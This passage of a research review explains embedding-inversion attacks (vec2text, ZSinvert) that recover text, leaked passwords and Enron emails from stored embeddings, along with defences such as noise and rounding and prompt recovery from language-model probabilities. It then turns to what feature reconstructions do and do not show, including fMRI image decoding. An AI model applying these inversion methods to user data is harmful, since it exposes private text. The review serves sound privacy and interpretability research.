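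It recovered only 26% of these notes exactly, and some errors would be hard to spot, such as "Rhona Arntson" becoming the equally plausible "Rhona Arpson".

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Seputis, Langerak and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested vec2text on leaked passwords, embedding 1,000 at each of three levels of difficulty. The version for OpenAI's model recovered 36% of the easy passwords (such as "josue12"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. A language model might guess that a number follows a name, but not which number, so these results are also good evidence that the embeddings contained that information. The version for GTR-base recovered none, and the researchers could not explain why.

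They also repeated the original experiments with the published models. They recovered 94.0% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, compared with 92.0% in the original experiments. On longer passages with OpenAI's embeddings, they recovered 8.1%, compared with 8.0% originally.

They could not reproduce the 60.9%, because Morris and colleagues had not released the model that produced it. The available model, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token texts. An inverter can therefore fail on an easy text just because of its length. Results on other kinds of text were also often lower than in the original paper. For a collection of short news-related tweets, BLEU was 57.7 instead of 80.7. Differences in model versions and sample sizes may explain part of this.

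### Noise as a defence

Morris and colleagues tested adding random noise to each number in the embedding as a simple defence. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 made search results only about 2% worse but cut vec2text's BLEU to 13% of its former level.

A short calculation suggests why so little noise has such a large effect. For an embedding of length 1 with 768 numbers, the noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, which lowers the cosine between the noisy and original embeddings to about 0.96. Search still works because unrelated documents are much further apart than that. But vec2text's last corrections depend on the difference between cosines of 0.99 and 1.00, which the noise hides.

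Seputis and Langerak tried rounding instead, storing each number in 8 bits. On a collection of arguments, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 with no loss in search quality. On short questions from the website Quora, it fell only from 35.9 to 27.3.

The rounded vector can still hold 6,144 bits, far more than the 480 a 32-token text could need. Vec2text had been trained only on unrounded embeddings, so much of the drop may be due to unfamiliar input. Seputis and Langerak warn that an attacker could train a model on rounded embeddings and recover some of the lost detail.

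### Inversion without training for each encoder

Vec2text needs a new pair of models for every embedding model, and training them takes millions of examples and about two days on four graphics cards. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed that requirement with a method called ZSinvert. It is closer to the 2014 search than to Vec2text, and it uses a language model as the prior.

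The language model writes a text one token at a time. At each step it proposes 30 likely next tokens for each unfinished text, and the program keeps the 30 versions whose embeddings are closest to the target. The first search starts from the prompt "tell me a story". Later searches prompt the model for a sentence similar to the best one so far. A separate correction model then compares the candidates and predicts the original. It learned from inversions of only one encoder, Contriever, but also worked on the other three.

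On 32-token passages, ZSinvert's F1 score was between 50 and 60 for all four encoders. Vec2text had scored 99 on its Wikipedia passages. ZSinvert usually recovers the subject and many of the words, but rarely the exact sentence.

For GTR, the correction model raised the F1 score from 31.8 to 54.4 but lowered the cosine similarity from 0.937 to 0.874. The text with the closer embedding was therefore less faithful to the original, as had happened with images in 2014. A cosine similarity very near 1 may identify a short text, but at 0.9 many texts have a similar meaning and different words, and which one the search finds depends partly on what the language model tends to write.

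Zhang and colleagues also inverted the embeddings of emails from Enron, the American energy company. They asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original, and it answered yes for 82% to 92% of them, depending on the encoder. This test is lenient, because a reconstruction that revealed only the topic could pass. Some reconstructions revealed more, including one that recovered the place name St. Lucie and the sender's excitement about a picture making money.

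Adding noise of 0.01 to GTR embeddings lowered ZSinvert's F1 score only from 54.4 to 53.8. The noise that prevents an exact reconstruction leaves the general meaning intact, which embeddings need to be useful for search.

### Newer commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed alongside GTR-base. They trained new vec2text models for all three on 8.8 million web passages, then tested them on 800 texts of each of five kinds, each 60 to 80 characters long. They allowed only five corrections and no beam search. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and any spaces at the start or end.

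| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

These rates are much lower than 92%, but the attack was much weaker, so they do not show that newer embeddings are safer. In this test, both commercial models were easier to invert than GTR-base on every kind of text. Their vectors are longer (1,536 and 1,024 numbers), but the models also differ in other ways, and Elaasar and Lopes do not attribute the result to length. They trained each attack only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

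The health-related texts were short requests to a chatbot, not medical records. Many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete easily. The paraphrases had the same meaning as the general instructions but different wording, and the attack recovered fewer of them from every encoder. Both results would be expected if the language model supplied part of the text, though other differences between the texts could also explain them.

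Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they did not measure the language model's contribution. One way to measure it would be to give the attack the embedding of a different text. Any words of the original text it still produced would have come from general patterns of language the model had learned, or from chance.

*Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes another control. The researchers hide some words in a sentence and calculate how likely a language model is to fill in the original words or similar ones, with and without the sentence's embedding. If the embedding makes the original words more likely than the similar ones, it has supplied information that the visible words and the language model did not, which is also why the blue apple of 2015 was good evidence.

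### From class scores to next-token probabilities

Before it writes a token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, much as an image classifier calculates a score for every class. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris and four colleagues reconstructed prompts from these probabilities, including those of Llama-2, as Elaasar and Lopes note. Two prompts asking for the capital of France may both make "Paris" almost certain but lead to slightly different probabilities for thousands of other tokens. Those differences can reveal how each prompt was worded, just as the scores for wrong classes helped to reveal the colour of an apple. The attacker needs the model's probabilities instead of a stored embedding.

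## What a successful reconstruction shows, and what it does not

An attacker who steals an embedding only wants the text back. Researchers who invert a network to understand it want to draw conclusions about the network, and since about 2018 they have argued over which conclusions a reconstruction supports. Allakhverdov and colleagues, who ranked current image encoders in 2025, called the quality of a reconstruction "a direct measure of how much information the encoder's features preserve". People commonly draw four conclusions of this kind:

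- A detail in the reconstruction is present in the features.
- The network uses that detail.
- The features hold the detail in a form that is easy to read.
- A detail missing from the reconstruction is gone from the features.

Experiments can test each of these, but the picture alone does not establish any of them.

### An encrypted image

A reconstruction can fail even when a layer has kept all the information in its input. Suppose that a layer encrypts a photograph with a fixed secret key. Anyone who has the key can restore every pixel, so the whole photograph is present in the layer's output. But if the cipher is good, a decoder trained on many pairs of photographs and their encrypted versions will learn nothing useful and will return the average photograph every time.

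Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar case, a set of intercepted messages in code. In standard information theory, the messages reveal a great deal about the enemy's plans, because the theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues instead choose a limited family V of readers, such as all linear formulas, and ask how much the features help the best reader in it. If Y is the detail in question, the usable information is

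I_V(Φ → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Φ).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error a reader in V can achieve without the features, and H_V(Y | Φ) is the lowest with them. The error of one prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the reader gave the correct answer.

A layer that takes a two-pixel image as input shows how this differs from mutual information. Each pixel is black (0) or white (1), and the four possible images are equally likely. The layer passes on the first pixel, a, unchanged. It also uses a as the key to a very weak cipher, replacing the second pixel, b, with 1 if the two pixels differ and 0 if they match.

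| Image (a, b) | Output |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

A reader that can only compute a weighted sum of its two inputs and turn it into a probability can read b from the pixels almost without error. To read b from the outputs, it would have to separate (0, 1) and (1, 0), where b is white, from (0, 0) and (1, 1), where b is black. No straight line does this, so its best strategy is to answer 50% every time, as it would without seeing the outputs.

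| Reader | Usable information about b in the pixels | In the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| No limit (mutual information) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An invertible layer leaves mutual information unchanged, but this one removed all the information that the simple reader could use. Another layer that compared the two outputs would restore it. Computation can therefore create usable information, so the data processing inequality does not apply to it. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because usable information increases when a network makes the class of a photograph easier to predict.

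Mutual information is also a poor way to compare layers. Geiger explains that when pixel values vary continuously, it is infinite in networks with common activation functions such as tanh. For a dataset of N images, it is log N at every layer of most networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses usable information instead, partly because mutual information is hard to estimate.

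A decoder's pixel error measures usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear decoders with a fixed spread of errors, usable information equals the drop in squared error compared with always predicting the average. The same algebra holds for other decoders that minimize squared error. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder, working from AlexNet's last layer, had about a third less squared error than the mean image. Training may not have found the best decoder of that design, so the usable information for such decoders was at least about a third of the pixel variance. Similarly, the ranking by Allakhverdov and colleagues depends on what a decoder with four transformer layers could extract, which may be less than the encoders preserve.

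### Reading a detail and using it

A powerful enough model trained to read a network's features can make almost any features look easy to read. Researchers who study language models met this problem with probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's features. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang assigned each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this only by memorizing which word has which label. If this kind of probe does well on both tasks, its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the features.

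The colour swaps in SigLIP2's features are better evidence by this standard than the reconstructions, because they use a single matrix, which has little capacity to decode colours that are encoded only in a complicated form.

A detail that is easy to recover from a network's features may play no part in its output. i-RevNet, for example, kept every pixel until its last step but needed little of that information to choose a class. To test whether a network uses a detail, researchers have to change the detail and measure the effect on the output. By this test, Rathjens and colleagues' recolouring experiment suggests that ViT uses colour for its task and DETR does not. The colour-swapping matrix could also test this if researchers passed the altered features to a network that performs a task instead of to a decoder.

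Onoo and colleagues propose defining representation without reference to use. Features represent whatever a given readout method can recover from them, regardless of what caused them. This definition works well for dreams and illusions, in which brain activity carries content that does not match anything in front of the eyes. But it also implies that an encrypted photograph represents the original only for a reader who has the key, and it leaves open whether the network uses the content.

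### Measuring what the prior supplied

A decoder trained on photographs returns something like a photograph for almost any input. To judge its output, one needs to know how often it would look just as convincing if the features contained nothing about the image. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the strength of the evidence as a ratio:

Pr(convincing | content came from the features) / Pr(convincing | it did not).

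In one illustration, genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90% of the time. The ratio is 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead to use the reconstruction to pick the original out of 100 candidates, a genuine one might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, a ratio of 90.

One way to measure the lower number is to give the trained decoder the features of a different image. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose reporting how far the score then falls. Suppose a decoder scores 80% with the right features, 78% with those of another image from the same category, and 50% with those of an image from another category. Nearly all of its success then comes from recognizing the category, such as dog, and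 little from recovering details of the particular dog. They have not yet validated the measure on independent data.

Another control is to train a decoder on the features of an untrained network. Random filters can preserve much of an image, so a good reconstruction from a trained network may reflect the architecture rather than anything the network learned. If reconstructions from the trained and untrained networks are equally good, training has not made the images easier or harder for this decoder to reconstruct.

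Images unlike the decoder's training data test the prior more directly, because the prior contains no typical content for them. The decoder for adversarially trained classifiers was trained only on ImageNet photographs, and it passed such a test by reproducing handwritten digits. Such images would also reveal colours that come only from the prior, such as the green grass that the 2015 decoders produced from greyscale descriptors.

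### Pictures from brain scans

Researchers argued over these controls in work on reconstructing what people see from fMRI scans. The newer methods first use regression to predict an image's features, including its CLIP features, from brain activity. A diffusion model then turns the predicted features into pictures, which look strikingly realistic.

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues tested two of these methods, Brain-Diffuser and one by Takagi and Nishimoto. Both had used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains up to 30,000 samples of each person's brain activity, taken while they looked at photographs. For comparison, the team also tested iCNN, an older method that searches for an image whose VGG19 features match those predicted from brain activity.

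On a second dataset, whose test images came from categories absent from the training set, the two newer methods still produced realistic pictures, but these were far less accurate. They turned simple geometric shapes into realistic scenes. iCNN gave faithful results on both datasets. The second dataset has only about 8,000 scans per person, which might explain part of the decline. But when Shirakawa and colleagues removed one kind of content at a time from the original dataset and kept the amount of training data equal, for many of the removed kinds the predicted CLIP features never matched the correct kind.

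The regression helps to explain why. For new brain activity, it predicts the features

ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ,

where the yᵢ are the features of the training images and the weights mᵢ depend on the brain activity. Every prediction is a mixture of training features. In this dataset, the features of the image captions formed only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the test images fell into the same clusters. Predictions therefore tend to land near a familiar cluster, an effect that Shirakawa and colleagues call output dimension collapse. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) studies sparse regression as a remedy, in which each feature depends on only a few of the brain measurements.

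Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test image and showed the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data so that it no longer corresponded to any image, repeated this selection, and still found convincing examples. Such examples can arise by chance. If the outputs fall at random into 40 equally common kinds, the chance that at least one of five is the right kind is 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%. Among 1,000 test images, there would be about 120 apparent successes to choose from. Brain-Diffuser's published results did not involve this selection.

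The usual score can also hide the problem. It measures how often a reconstruction is closer to its own original than to another test image. If a method recognizes categories perfectly but cannot distinguish images within them, and there are k equally common categories, its expected score is

0.5/k + (1 − 1/k).

That is 75% for two categories and almost 99% for 40.

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much brain data the methods need. They compressed the roughly 14,000 measurements that Brain-Diffuser uses into 50 numbers and retrained the method on those. It kept 75% to 100% of its original score on four similarity measures. However, the method also scored well when random noise replaced the brain data, so these percentages partly reflect the prior. And 50 numbers can describe much more than a choice among 40 categories, so the result does not show that the brain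 data contributed only a category.

Other evidence favours Brain-Diffuser. The review by Zhang and colleagues compiles tests in which 500 people chose between two reconstructions that the same method had made from different brain responses. The method used the same prior for both pictures, so only the brain data could make one a better match. People chose correctly 80.1% of the time for Brain-Diffuser, 74.5% for iCNN, and 49.6% for Takagi and Nishimoto's method, which is no better than guessing. Brain-Diffuser's pictures therefore depend on the brain data, though recognizing the category could account for much of that score.

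In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main criticism with three decoders, two of them newer. They removed all images of one broad concept, such as animals, from a person's training data, then tested the decoder only on images of that concept. The table shows how often the reconstruction contained the right object, such as a zebra. For the last column, they also trained the decoder on a separate network's predictions of how the person's brain would respond to new images of the concept.

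| Decoder | Concept in training data | Concept removed | Removed, but with predicted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% |

Without the concept, MindEye2 lost more than three quarters of the objects, but its score on the usual comparison using CLIP features fell only from 93.0% to 83.5%. Brain-IT declined less, keeping almost two thirds of its successes.

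A comparison in feature space can also be circular if the reconstruction method optimized the same features that the test measures. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) raised this among other concerns in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, where they reanalysed a study of mental imagery. Pictures made only from predicted CLIP features scored about 75% when compared with the originals on CLIP features, but hardly better than chance when compared on pixels.

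### When a reconstruction fails

The last column of the table also shows why a failed reconstruction is weak evidence that information is missing. All three columns used the same test scans, but better-trained decoders recovered many of the objects that had seemed missing. Those decoders may only have learned one more category, but the scans must have contained enough information to recognize it.

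In their 2024 paper, Shirakawa and colleagues inverted the features of VGG19, a 19-layer network, using three different priors, and found that the prior affected how deep into the network they could recover images. Direct pixel search worked reasonably well up to about the 11th layer. Searching through an untrained image generator worked up to the 13th, and through a generator trained on photographs, up to the 15th. With pixel search alone, they might have concluded that the 15th layer had lost the image. However, the trained generator can also add typical details of its own, so its success at the 15th layer is weaker evidence than the success of pixel search at the 11th. Similarly, a trained decoder recovered objects from class scores after searches had returned noise.

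To show that features have lost a detail, we need two images that differ in that detail but have the same features. No method could then tell from the features which image they came from. The joined images that Jacobsen and colleagues built in 2018 meet this condition for a classifier's scores. If the features differ even slightly, they still contain the detail in principle, but recovering it depends on the method and the precision of the features.

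### The same dispute about language models

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different features at the last token. They tested about five billion pairs of prompts and found none with the same features. They also recovered prompts exactly by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. They conclude that missing information is not the reason when a probe or an inversion fails.

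A unique code for each input does not make the information easy to read or show that the model uses it, since an encrypted image also has a unique code. The exact recovery needed the features at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last token alone to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice. The proof also assumes that prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, and Nikolaou and colleagues describe extending it to vision transformers as an open problem.

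Other researchers try to learn how a language model works by having a second one describe the first one's features in words. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that such descriptions can score well on the usual tests just by reconstructing the first model's input. A defender of the method can reply that the tests are at fault. A better test would require information that the first model had learned in training and that neither its prompt nor the second model could supply.
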